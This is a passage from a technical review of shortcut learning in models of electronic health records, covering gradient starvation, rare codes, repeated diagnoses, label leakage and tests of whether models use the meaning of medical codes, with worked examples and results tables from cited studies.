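The hidden code for the invented patient in the first section might be I50.9, unspecified heart failure. If 60% of patients with the same surrounding codes have I50.9 in that position and 25% have a more specific heart failure code, the model's average loss is lowest when it predicts those shares. This is true whether the shares come from the disease, treatment guidelines or coders who prefer the unspecified code.

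Unlike skip-gram, a masked-code model uses the whole context at once, so it can learn that furosemide suggests heart failure in one combination of codes and kidney disease in another. But the context often contains few codes. Rasmy and colleagues report that patients in Med-BERT's pretraining data had an average of 15 codes each, from a vocabulary of 82,603.

Next-event training uses only the past:

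loss = −Σ log p(cᵢ₊₁ | c₁, …, cᵢ).

*Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling* (2026) describes two large models of this type, ETHOS and CoMET. ETHOS predicts by generating possible continuations of a patient's record. The order of events gives these models some information about which condition causes which, since diabetes usually precedes the nerve damage it causes. But the order in which events enter the record also depends on appointments and billing.

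Codes within a visit often have no reliable order, so some models predict the whole next visit at once, much as CLMBR predicts a whole day. Their loss, binary cross-entropy, adds −log p for every code that appears and −log(1 − p) for every code that does not. Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, trained such a model on 1.29 million patients in New York and found that repeated codes were a problem. Chronic diagnoses recur across visits, so a model can lower its loss considerably by copying them from the patient's history.

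To counter this, Rajamohan and colleagues gave less weight in the loss to codes the patient already had. They measured the share of correct warnings that came at or before the first recorded diagnosis. For dementia and pancreatic cancer, reducing the weight on repeats raised this share but lowered overall precision and recall. The ordinary accuracy scores had partly reflected the prediction of repeated codes. This is evidence about what the model relied on as well as how accurate it was, but it concerns repeats of one code, not the co-occurrence of different codes.

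None of these losses prevents a model from representing what the codes mean. A model that represented furosemide as a treatment for fluid retention might predict unusual combinations of codes better than one that had only learned which codes occur together. But such a representation lowers the loss only if it improves predictions, and for common combinations the records already contain enough examples for a model to get the probabilities right without it.

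### A useful code that misleads at another hospital

Even a perfectly trained model can rely on the wrong code. In a hypothetical hospital, 20% of patients have a certain disease. Its software bundles code S with the usual orders for suspected cases, so S appears in the records of 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others. Code C represents a clinically central finding and appears in the records of 70% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others. S and C are independent both among patients with the disease and among those without it.

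Of 10,000 patients, 540 (2,000 × 0.9 × 0.3) have the disease and S but not C, and 720 (8,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) have S but neither C nor the disease. The risk for a patient with S alone is therefore 540/1,260, or 43%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Codes in the record | With the disease | Without it | Risk at this hospital | Risk at a second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and C | 1,260 | 80 | 94% | 64% |
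| S alone | 540 | 720 | 43% | 7.7% |
| C alone | 140 | 720 | 16% | 64% |
| Neither | 60 | 6,480 | 0.9% | 7.7% |

The second hospital has the same disease rate and records C in the same way, but its software adds S to the records of 30% of patients, whether or not they have the disease. The risk there therefore depends only on C. A model from the first hospital would give a patient with S alone a risk of 43%, more than five times the true figure. It would give a patient with C alone a risk of 16%, about a quarter of the true figure.

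The model's probabilities were correct for the first hospital, and a test on new patients from that hospital would show no problem. Its AUROC is 0.95 there but falls to 0.67 at the second hospital. A model that used only C would score 0.80 at both. Nothing in the first hospital's data favours that model, because ignoring S makes the predictions there worse.

### How an easy feature crowds out others

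The way models learn can strengthen the preference for S. Each training step changes every weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the loss. With cross-entropy loss, each patient's contribution to the gradient is proportional to p − y, the predicted probability minus the outcome. For a patient with the disease, p − y is −0.4 if the model predicts 60% and −0.01 if it predicts 99%.

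In the example, a logistic regression might start by giving everyone a 20% risk. The average gradient is then 0.128 for the weight of S and 0.096 for the weight of C, so the weight of S grows faster. Once the model has fitted S, the gradient for C drops to 0.045, which is still enough for this simple model to reach the correct weight for C eventually. But if S appeared in 99% of patients with the disease and 1% of the others, the gradient for C would drop to 0.006, about 6% of its initial value. Training might well end before the weight of C had grown much.

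*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of less frequent ones, and named this effect gradient starvation. Under the formal definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy when two linked features differ in strength, assuming two classes and a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear model. In one of its experiments, shifting the data points slightly made it possible to separate two classes by horizontal position alone. The network then ignored vertical position, even with longer training or a different optimiser.

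*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains that once the shortcut fits most examples, the model tends to memorise the exceptions instead of learning the feature that would explain them. As a remedy, it proposes training a model of the inputs within each class.

Neural networks also tend to rely on simple features, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when there were 249 complex ones, although they learned the complex features with full accuracy when the simple one was missing. In health records, the presence of a single code is about as simple as a feature can be, whereas a clinical state such as worsening heart failure may show only in a combination of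 drugs, tests and dates.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a similar contrast mathematically. In their data, the label depends on whether two features match, while a third feature, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most examples. They proved that a small network learns the shortcut first, and does so exponentially fast. Its accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong, even with enough data to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent. But the proof requires the share of examples where the shortcut is wrong to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When that share is fixed, like the 10% of patients for whom S is misleading, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually also learns the real rule and keeps the shortcut.

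A model can rely on a shortcut even when another feature determines the label completely. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with one perfect feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and 298 columns of noise. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as the perfect feature's. The model classified every training example correctly, but got fewer than 40% right when the shortcut's relation to the label was reversed. Many sets of weights fit such data perfectly, and gradient descent tends towards the set that separates the classes by the widest margin relative to its total size. The shortcut needs only a small weight because its values are large, and the model can use the noise to memorise the examples where the shortcut is wrong.

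Puli and colleagues reduced this reliance in image and text tasks with losses that favour equal margins for all examples. The choice of loss should matter less for forecasting disease, because no code recorded today determines who will have heart failure next year. In the two-hospital example, S improves the best possible prediction at the first hospital, and changing the loss alone would not alter that.

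These experiments measure reliance directly, by removing features or reversing their relation to the label, but they use synthetic data, images and text instead of medical codes. The preference for an easy feature can be temporary. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that, in a test with coloured digits, the network learned the colour quickly but later came to rely mainly on the digit.

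### When more data helps

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) offers an explanation of when a network switches from one feature to another. It treats learning as compression, with a total length of L + N × D bits. L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits needed per example because the model's predictions are imperfect. Here are invented figures for three models.

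| What the model uses | L | D | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple shortcut | 100 | 0.05 | Below 22,500 |
| Stable features | 1,000 | 0.01 | 22,500 to 900,000 |
| Everything, including signs of which hospital a patient is in | 10,000 | 0 | Above 900,000 |

As the training data grows, the accuracy gained from the stable features first outweighs their extra complexity, and later the same becomes true of each hospital's habits. A model that has learned both predicts best on the training hospitals but may fail at a new one. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digit images with added colours and watermarks, and the features the networks used changed much as the theory predicted. The same may well happen with health records, since local laboratory codes can reveal where a patient was treated. In the two-hospital example, a model that used only C would be no simpler than one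 that used only S, and less accurate, so under this theory no number of patients from the first hospital would make training favour C.

### The long tail

A few codes appear very often, and most appear very rarely. In *EHRAdapt*, Goncalves, Liu and Ray (2026) trained models on the records of about 4 million patients in Northern California. The most common event in their training data appeared about 87.6 million times, while the median event appeared about 20 times. Each pass through the data involved about 721 million predictions. If a model gave a median event a probability 22,000 times too low at each of its 20 occurrences, the average loss would rise by only about 0.0000003. A model can therefore have a good average loss and still predict rare codes badly.

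Rare codes also get few useful updates. Goncalves and colleagues explain that their model uses a code's vector both as an input and as a possible answer. As an input, the vector changes only when the code appears in a patient's history. As a possible answer, it changes at every step, because the model scores the whole vocabulary each time. Nearly all of those changes lower a rare code's predicted probability. In *ADAPCLA*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that in next-visit training, these many changes can outweigh the few that raise it.

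A model should give a rare code a low average probability, but learning which patients get the code is harder. If 8 of a code's 20 occurrences are alongside furosemide, the true share could plausibly be from 22% to 61%, and the model has to estimate thousands of such relations from the same 20 occurrences. Skip-gram adds to the problem because it penalises errors on infrequent pairs less.

The choice of optimiser can make even the average probability too low. With plain gradient descent, the upward and downward pushes balance when a code's average predicted probability matches its frequency. Many models use optimisers such as Adam, which divide each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) shows that this lowers the balance point for rare tokens. The typical gradient size is largest just after a rare token appears,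 which weakens the upward push. It then decays over the long gap before the token appears again, which strengthens the downward pushes. The bias remains even when the learning rate is close to zero.

A token's rarity can also affect where its vector sits relative to the others. In a language model trained on ordinary text, *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) found that rare and frequent tokens occupied separate regions, so the vectors partly reflected frequency instead of meaning. If the same happens with medical codes, a rare type of heart failure could end up closer to other rare diseases than to common heart failure.

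The long tail of codes probably makes a model more likely to learn shortcuts, because the codes that identify a disease most precisely are often rare, while codes for routine tests, unspecified diagnoses and other items billed with the disease are common. The model sees far more examples of the common codes, and once they fit most patients, gradient starvation leaves less signal for learning the rare ones. Goncalves and colleagues try to compensate by giving every code a starting vector based on its description.

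## Which shortcuts have been found in models of health records?

Researchers have found that models of real health records copy diagnoses a patient already has, use codes that hospitals add only after the patient has left, and learn who gets diagnosed instead of who is ill. Some of these shortcuts are much more relevant to diagnosis co-occurrence than others, and none of the studies isolates the co-occurrence of different diagnoses as the cause of a deployed model's failure.

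### Repeating old diagnoses

Copying chronic diagnoses from a patient's history lowers a model's loss and can raise its test scores. Suppose 1,000 patients in a test have a dementia code at their next visit, and 900 of them already had one. A model that only copies old codes finds those 900, a recall of 90%, but it misses all 100 new cases, which are the only ones a doctor would want a warning about.

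Rajamohan and colleagues discouraged copying by giving repeated codes less weight in the loss, which made warnings more timely but lowered overall precision and recall. If a code appears at the next visit and the patient has already had it c times, they multiply its loss by δᶜ, or by a set minimum if that is larger. With δ = 0.5, a first occurrence has full weight, a second has half and a third has a quarter. They plotted the trade-off for several values of δ but did not report its size in numbers.

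The new loss is designed to make the model underestimate repeats, which costs it some accuracy on them, so the drop in overall accuracy doesn't measure how much copying had inflated the original score. If a code has true probability p and weight w, the loss is lowest when the model predicts wp / (wp + 1 − p). For a code that has appeared twice before and has an 80% chance of returning, w is 0.25 and the loss is lowest at a prediction of 50%.

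*Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, reports that the share of timely warnings for heart attacks nearly doubled between no down-weighting and δ = 0.25. The team also ran a test on seven diseases in which copying could not help, because it excluded patients who already had a code for the disease or received one within a year of the prediction. With δ = 0.5, the average AUROC rose from 0.772 to 0.780 for disease within two years, and from 0.751 to 0.752 within five. The effect varied by disease. AUROC rose by 0.020 for knee osteoarthritis at two years, but fell by 0.046 for pancreatic cancer at five years under the strongest down-weighting.

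Copying therefore seems to have distorted the mixed test much more than it harmed the model's ability to rank people who don't yet have the disease. Down-weighting did not reliably help at another hospital either. When Gao and colleagues applied their models to the Stanford patients in EHRSHOT without further training, the version with no down-weighting scored highest on four of six new diagnoses. This comparison is rough because the models could use only a quarter of the Stanford data rows, and lupus and coeliac disease had about 20 positive examples each.

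The same study checked for a simpler shortcut. Older patients and patients who visit often get more diagnoses, so a model could predict fairly well from age and the number of visits alone. Among patients aged 45 or over, the best model built on such basic facts reached an AUROC of 0.739 for predicting heart failure within two years, compared with 0.810 for the full model. The full model must also use other information in the records, which could be co-occurrence, clinical meaning or both.

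All this is good evidence that repeated codes can inflate scores, but a model that never copied earlier codes could still rely entirely on the co-occurrence of different codes.

### Copied-forward records

Some of the repetition comes from clinicians and coders, who often carry a diagnosis forward from one visit to the next because the condition is chronic or for billing purposes. In *Context Clues* (ICLR 2025), Wornow, Bedi and colleagues examined how models handle such records. They trained models on the records of 2.5 million patients, which averaged 1,364 events per patient but only 237 different ones.

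They then divided the EHRSHOT patients into quarters by how repetitive their records were, and compared the models' Brier scores on 14 tasks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Llama and Mamba are types of neural network that can process longer records than CLMBR-T-base.

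| Model | Events it reads at once | Brier score, least repetitive quarter | Brier score, most repetitive quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLMBR-T-base | 512 | 0.0647 | 0.0805 |
| Llama | About 4,000 | 0.0627 | 0.0770 |
| Mamba | About 1,000 | 0.0644 | 0.0790 |
| Mamba | About 16,000 | 0.0605 | 0.0746 |

The error is 23% to 24% higher for the most repetitive records. Wornow and colleagues conclude that repetition harms the models and that longer inputs make them more robust. Longer inputs reduce the error in every quarter, but they hardly narrow the gap between quarters, which is 0.0146 for the Mamba model with shorter inputs and 0.0141 for the one with longer inputs.

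It is doubtful that repetition causes the gap. People with repetitive records are probably sicker, so the outcomes may be more common among them, which alone would raise the Brier score. A model that gives every patient the average risk p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.065 if 7% of patients have the outcome and 0.082 if 9% do. A small difference in outcome rates could therefore produce a gap of this size. The measure of repetition is also crude, as Wornow and colleagues acknowledge. It treats a repeated blood test in intensive care, which brings new information each time, the same as a hypertension code copied for the tenth time. The study shows that models make larger errors on repetitive records, but not that they rely on the copied codes.

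### Codes for related conditions

In *Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer*, Redekop, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn about different diagnosis codes. They trained a next-event model on the records of patients in Los Angeles from before 2022, then tested it on later records. In one test, they checked whether the model predicted 12 conditions three or six months ahead. When they counted only its top prediction at each step, the model caught 5.7% of the heart failure cases due within three months and raised a false alarm for 0.16% of other patients. When they counted its top 20 predictions, the figures rose to 53.6% and 10.3%.

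Redekop and colleagues warn that a test based on one code can overestimate a model's performance, because the model may rely on correlated codes in the patient's history without capturing any causal relationship. For example, depression codes often follow codes for anxiety, personality disorders or an unspecified mood disorder, and heart failure codes often follow codes for hypertensive heart disease or cardiomyopathy.

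Some of these examples are more worrying than others. Anxiety often comes before depression in patients as well as in their records, so an anxiety code is probably a reasonable predictor of depression in most hospitals. But when a depression code follows a code for an unspecified mood disorder, it may only be a more precise name for the same illness.

The heart failure example has a similar problem. In the American version of ICD-10, hypertensive heart disease with heart failure has the code I11.0, and coders are instructed to add a second code from the heart failure group, I50. Redekop and colleagues shortened every diagnosis code to its first three characters, which turns I11.0 into I11, so some patients with I11 in their history already had heart failure. If a coder left out the second code at first and added it at a later visit, a model that predicted I50 would be scored as correctly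 predicting a new disease when the disease was already in the record.

Redekop and colleagues warn about this kind of co-occurrence but did not measure how much such cases raise their scores. One way to measure this would be to repeat the test without patients who have a closely related code. They did look at attention, the weights the model uses to combine information from earlier codes. When the model predicted heart failure, the codes with the most attention included atrial fibrillation, fluid retention and heart failure itself, so some of these predictions probably repeated an existing diagnosis. For depression, they included obesity, allergic rhinitis and sleep apnoea. High attention does not prove that the prediction would change without the code, so these lists are only a hint of what the model relies on.

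### Codes that arrive too late

Label leakage occurs when a model's input includes information from after the event it is meant to predict. For example, a patient might enter hospital with unexplained abdominal pain, be diagnosed with appendicitis, go into septic shock, and die after a cardiac arrest a few days later. On the first day her record shows only abdominal pain, but the final list of diagnosis codes, which researchers might use to "predict" her death, includes the cardiac arrest.

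Ramadan, Liu and colleagues deliberately built such models in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (JAMA Network Open, December 2025). They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, 2.0% of which ended in death, and gave three standard models only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. The AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for boosted trees and 0.971 for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. These scores are better than those of published models that also had many other kinds of data.

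In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, one for brain death by 113 and one for palliative care by 98. Doctors could not use these codes for an early warning. Ramadan and colleagues did not test a model with only the codes known at admission, so their study doesn't show how much of the 0.976 comes from leakage.

Ramadan and colleagues also checked how common the practice is by reviewing 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, favouring those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current admission, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that admission, although coders assign these codes after discharge, as is documented for both datasets. Flags that mark a condition as present on admission do not solve the problem, because coders add them after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues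 recommend using only data that the hospital's system had already stored at the moment of prediction, which may mean using only diagnosis codes from earlier admissions.

Leakage is a shortcut because the codes that make the model accurate will be missing when a hospital uses the model. But it has little to do with whether the model has learned what diagnoses mean or only which ones occur together. A model that fully represented what brain death is would use the brain death code just as much.

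Two other influential codes were for conditions that are rarely fatal. Transient loss of vision multiplied the odds of death by 96, almost as much as palliative care, and acute sinusitis multiplied them by 37. Ramadan and colleagues describe such codes as rare diagnoses that happened to be more frequent among the patients who died. In the boosted trees, a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code. The researchers suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code may signal a low risk of death. If so, the model relied on clinicians' recording habits rather than on any effect of the injury itself, but nobody tested this explanation.

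### Signals from care

The best-known example of a diagnosis misleading a model comes from the 1990s, when researchers trained models to predict death from pneumonia. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk, although medically asthma is a reason to expect a higher risk. The association was real in their data because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used this pattern to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger, but the researchers found the problem before any hospital relied on the model. They also decided against using their most accurate model, a neural network, on patients because they could not rule out that it had learned the same pattern and others like it.

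The hour at which staff order a test carries a similar signal, and the presence of the test can also reveal a diagnosis. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied UK Biobank volunteers whose haemoglobin A1c was in the diabetes range when they joined. Among those whose general practice had measured it in the previous year, 99% already had a diagnosis or treatment for diabetes on record, compared with 39% of the others. A model that receives the test order can therefore often infer the diagnosis without the result.

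UK Biobank took blood from every volunteer, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Jeong and colleagues could therefore compare the blood results of 186,449 people with their medical records and find those who probably had an unrecorded condition. They trained two versions of the same boosted-tree model on identical inputs, one to predict recorded diagnoses and the other to predict abnormal blood results. They then used each version to select the 10% of people without a recorded diagnosis who would be tested first.

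| | Diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with an abnormal result but no record of the condition | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of these with a record five years later | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Shortfall in cases found by the model trained on recorded diagnoses | 26% | 23% | 29% |

Finding one case of anaemia took 15 tests with the model trained on recorded diagnoses and 11 with the model trained on blood results. Random testing would have taken 33.

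The way researchers score such models can hide the problem. Jeong and colleagues trained another model to predict which people would receive an anaemia diagnosis within five years. Its AUROC was 0.06 higher than that of the model trained on blood results when both were scored on those later diagnoses, but 0.08 lower when both were scored on the blood results. Researchers using future diagnosis codes as the target would thus have chosen the model that was worse at finding anaemia. Future codes are a better target for diabetes, which doctors usually record quickly. Even so, 48% of people first recorded as having diabetes in the year after joining already had blood sugar in the diabetes range when they joined, so a model that predicts these diagnoses is partly detecting existing disease.

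Borderline cases do not explain the shortfall for anaemia, which grew to 48% when Jeong and colleagues counted only people with clearly low haemoglobin. Still, a single blood result is not a diagnosis, and some doctors may have reasonably decided that a borderline value did not need one.

This is strong evidence that models learn clinicians' diagnostic habits along with the disease. It is weaker evidence about co-occurrence between codes, because the problem was in the target the model learned to predict. The shortfall remained even when Jeong and colleagues removed the patients' code history from the inputs.

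Jeong and colleagues also cite two findings from other groups. A sepsis model did much worse when researchers tested it only on the period before treatment began, so part of its apparent accuracy came from clinicians who had already recognised the sepsis. The developers of a model trained on long sequences of diagnosis codes noted that it had also learned patterns that reflect only how the data were put together. The second finding is closer to diagnosis co-occurrence, but it comes from a research model and does not show a failure in use.

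### What the success of simple counts implies

If a model that only counts codes matches a more complex one, both may rely on co-occurrence, but the match doesn't prove it. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison so far. It tested three kinds of model on eight EHRSHOT tasks. The first counted diagnoses and drugs in two periods, the last year and everything before it. The second was CLMBR. The third was a pair of language models, one that summarized the patient's record and another that made a prediction from the summary. The table shows the AUROC for each patient's earliest prediction.

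| Task | Counts | CLMBR | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hospital stay | 0.816 | 0.795 | 0.811 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.844 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Readmission | 0.741 | 0.696 | 0.776 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| Hypertension | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.682 |
| Heart attack | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.770 |
| Hyperlipidaemia | 0.732 | 0.707 | 0.713 |
| Lupus | 0.704 | 0.719 | 0.837 |

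Counts came first on five of the eight tasks by AUROC, including a lead of 0.0004 on intensive care, and on six of eight by AUPRC. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with each patient's latest prediction and left out readmission, which had become too rare. Counts then led on four of seven tasks by AUROC and three of seven by AUPRC. Over all 30 comparisons, counts won 18, the language models 10 and CLMBR two. Many of the margins are small, and each column shows whichever of several versions scored best on the test data, so the exact tally is less reliable.

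The result implies that the detailed order of events adds little on these tasks. The count model ignores order within each period. In each of the four tasks Gao and colleagues examined, the five most influential features all came from the last year.

The count model's most influential features do not show that its associations are shortcuts. For pancreatic cancer, they were diseases of the gallbladder, bile ducts and digestive system. A tumour in the pancreas can block the bile duct, so these codes should be informative at any hospital. For heart attacks, they included existing heart disease and prescriptions for beta blockers. The features for readmission are harder to interpret because they include antihistamines and throat preparations as well as cancer.

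The count model also uses some medical knowledge. Gao and colleagues counted 388 categories of codes, drawn from the diagnosis and drug hierarchies, instead of individual codes, and this grouping improved the results on every task.

The result does not show what CLMBR or the language models rely on. A model could represent the meaning of every code and still perform worse than co-occurrence counts if past co-occurrence at Stanford, where all the patients came from, already predicts most of what can be predicted.

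### Evidence from clinical notes

None of these studies of coded records removed a related diagnosis from a patient's history and measured how the prediction changed. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, did something similar with text. They asked language models to decide from the social history in hospital notes whether the patient currently used drugs, had used them in the past, or had no recorded drug use. They measured how often the models reported drug use in notes where human annotators had found none.

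Llama-70B, given no examples, made this mistake in 66.2% of the notes that recorded alcohol use and 28.8% of those that did not. For smoking, the figures were 61.1% and 29.8%. Sakib and colleagues deleted the mentions of alcohol to test whether the words themselves were responsible, and the error rate in the alcohol notes fell to 55.2%.

The deletion shows that the model relied on the mention of one substance to infer another. But it closed less than a third of the gap between the two groups of notes, so something else about the alcohol notes also misled the model. Many of them also mention smoking, for example. Training a smaller model, Llama-8B, on notes of this kind reduced its errors in the alcohol notes from 73.1% to 32.4%. Deleting the mentions of alcohol reduced them further, to 26.9%, so the trained model still relied on those mentions, though less than before.

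Of these studies, this one measures reliance on co-occurrence most directly, because it changed the input and observed the effect. But it is only indirect evidence about models of medical codes. The task was to extract a fact from a note, which doesn't require guessing, whereas forecasting disease requires estimating probabilities. Llama-70B was also not trained on these notes for the task, so its association between alcohol and drugs probably came from its general training text rather than from a hospital's coding habits.

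A word that gives the patient's gender can also change a model's answer about a diagnosis. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether discharge summaries showed any of 16 diseases, then changed only that word and asked again. The medical evidence was the same both times, but the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and most often for hypertension.

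## How can one test whether a model uses the meaning of codes?

Researchers test whether a model uses the meaning of codes by changing one thing, such as the names of the codes, a single entry in a record or the hospital, and measuring how the predictions change. Accuracy on new patients from the same hospital isn't enough to tell, because a model can score well there whether or not it represents what the codes mean.

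| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless identifiers | Each name becomes a fixed random string | Which events occur, and when | Language models may handle random strings badly |
| Scrambled names | Names move from one event to another | The kind of language in the record | Test values end up under the wrong names |
| Atomic code tokens | Each name becomes a single new symbol | The language model and the events | The model may adapt poorly to new symbols |
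| Editing one code | One entry in a patient's history | The rest of the record | Related codes can stand in for the missing one |
| Matching | Which patients the researchers compare | The model's embedding of each patient | Matching removes sound associations as well as shortcuts |
| Probing | Nothing | The model | A model may not use everything its embeddings contain |
| Another hospital | The patients and the coding habits | The model | Accuracy can fall for several reasons at once |

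### Taking the names away

Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) ran the first three tests on one model in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*. Their method, tEHR, writes out a patient's record as text, with the name of each event, any test value and the time since the previous event. They then train a pretrained language model, Mistral-7B in the main experiments, in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in patients' records. It then learns a specific task, with a linear classifier that turns its representation of the whole record into a probability. Both stages keep Mistral's original weights fixed and adjust only a small set of added weights.

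The data came from MIMIC-IV. At admission, the models predicted death in intensive care and death in hospital. At discharge, they predicted return to intensive care and readmission within 30 days. Each prediction used only events from before it was made.

For the first test, Gupta and colleagues replaced each name with a meaningless identifier. A given code always got the same identifier, which preserved the pattern of co-occurrence. For the second, they shuffled names among events of the same kind within a patient's record, so one drug might get another drug's name. For the third, they added each code to Mistral's vocabulary as a single token with an untrained embedding, and put the model through the same two stages.

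They also trained several models that never receive the codes' names as input. One was a much smaller Transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) built for codes. In a variant, each code's embedding started as a language model's representation of the code's name. The table shows the AUROC for each model.

| Model | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission |
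|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with names | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |
| Mistral-7B with meaningless identifiers | 0.766 | 0.702 | 0.873 | 0.736 |
| Mistral-7B with scrambled names | 0.791 | 0.705 | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| Mistral-7B with atomic code tokens | 0.772 | 0.703 | 0.871 | 0.766 |
| Small Transformer on codes | 0.866 | 0.773 | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| Small Transformer, embeddings started from names | 0.843 | 0.778 | 0.897 | 0.766 |
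| CLMBR-T-base, fine-tuned | 0.861 | 0.762 | 0.915 | 0.762 |
| Boosted trees on code counts | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 |

Without the correct names, Mistral did worse on every task. For death in intensive care, atomic code tokens lowered its AUROC from 0.887 to 0.772. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model's accuracy comes partly from what it learned about words in pretraining, and not from its size alone. For readmission, atomic code tokens lowered AUROC by only 0.009, perhaps because the number of earlier hospital stays, which a model can count without names, already predicts much of the outcome.

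### How much of the fall comes from lost meaning?

The small Transformer, which was designed for codes, also received no names, yet it reached 0.866 for death in intensive care. That makes up 0.094 of the 0.115 that Mistral lost without names. Most of Mistral's loss therefore seems to reflect the difficulty of teaching a language model roughly 15,000 new symbols, rather than the value of the names.

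The boosted trees provide similar evidence. They used only the count of each code, without order or test values, yet they beat Mistral with atomic code tokens on both intensive care tasks. Mistral had evidently failed to learn some of the co-occurrence patterns that even simple counts contain. Its first stage of training took 5.45 GPU-hours, compared with 85.11 for the version with names and 96.11 for the small Transformer. Part of the difference from the version with names arises because an event takes up a median of 7.41 tokens as text and only one as a code, but that alone would reduce 85 hours only to about 11. More training might not have helped, though, because Gupta and colleagues stopped each run when results on validation data stopped improving. A network whose original weights stay fixed may adapt badly to symbols it has never encountered.

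Meaningless identifiers have a similar weakness, because random strings are unlike the text Mistral was trained on. The paper also doesn't say whether the researchers retrained the model on the altered records or only tested it on them. If they only tested it, part of the drop comes from the model's unfamiliarity with the identifiers.

Scrambling the names within a patient's record keeps ordinary medical language, which seems to make it a cleaner test, but it also separates each name from its place in the record, including the test value beside it. A sodium level of 140 might become a potassium level of 140, which no living patient has. Co-occurrence over the whole history survives, because a patient who received metformin and furosemide still has both names somewhere in her record. Deleting all test values lowered the AUROC for death in intensive care by 0.036, and scrambling lowered it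 by 0.096, so misplaced values could account for a good part of the drop. Scrambling only diagnoses and drugs, which have no test values, would show how much of the drop comes from misplaced values.

The gap between the best text model and the best code model on each task is a fairer estimate of how much the names help. It is 0.021 for both intensive care tasks, 0.017 for death in hospital and 0.010 for readmission. These gaps could also have other causes, because Mistral is far larger than the code models and received test values to one decimal place, whereas the small Transformer received them in ranges. When Gupta and colleagues used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the text version did worse than the small Transformer on all four tasks. Starting the small Transformer's embeddings from names made it worse at predicting deaths and barely better at the other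 two tasks. We would expect a larger improvement if lack of meaning were the model's main limitation, although later training may have overwritten what the names contributed.

The experiment shows that a language model uses names when it has them, but not that a code model relies on shortcuts. The small Transformer may have learned that furosemide and heart failure go together for reasons that hold in any hospital, and Mistral may have learned this hospital's billing habits under their English names. Training and test patients came from the same hospital, so a habit that helped either model in training would also help it in the test.

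### Codes that a language model already recognises

Al Nahian, Delcher and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems to contradict the tEHR result. In *Large Language Models for Drug Overdose Prediction from Longitudinal Medical Records*, they gave GPT-4o the insurance claims of 900 American patients, 300 of whom later had an overdose, without training it on the task. For overdoses within seven days, the model reached an F1 score of 54.3 with descriptions and 52.7 with raw codes. F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100, combines precision (the share of warnings that are right) and recall (the share of overdoses that the model predicts).

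With descriptions, GPT-4o caught 154 of the 300 overdoses and raised 113 false alarms. With codes, it caught 152 and raised 125. Both F1 scores are low, since flagging every patient in this sample would score 50. The Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.38 with descriptions and 0.35 with codes, which shows more clearly that the model did better than guessing. For overdoses within 30 days, F1 was 57.2 with descriptions and 54.3 with codes, a somewhat wider gap. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on another 900 patients, codes scored slightly higher than descriptions at seven days (70.6 against 70.0) and slightly lower at 30 (71.7 against 72.6).

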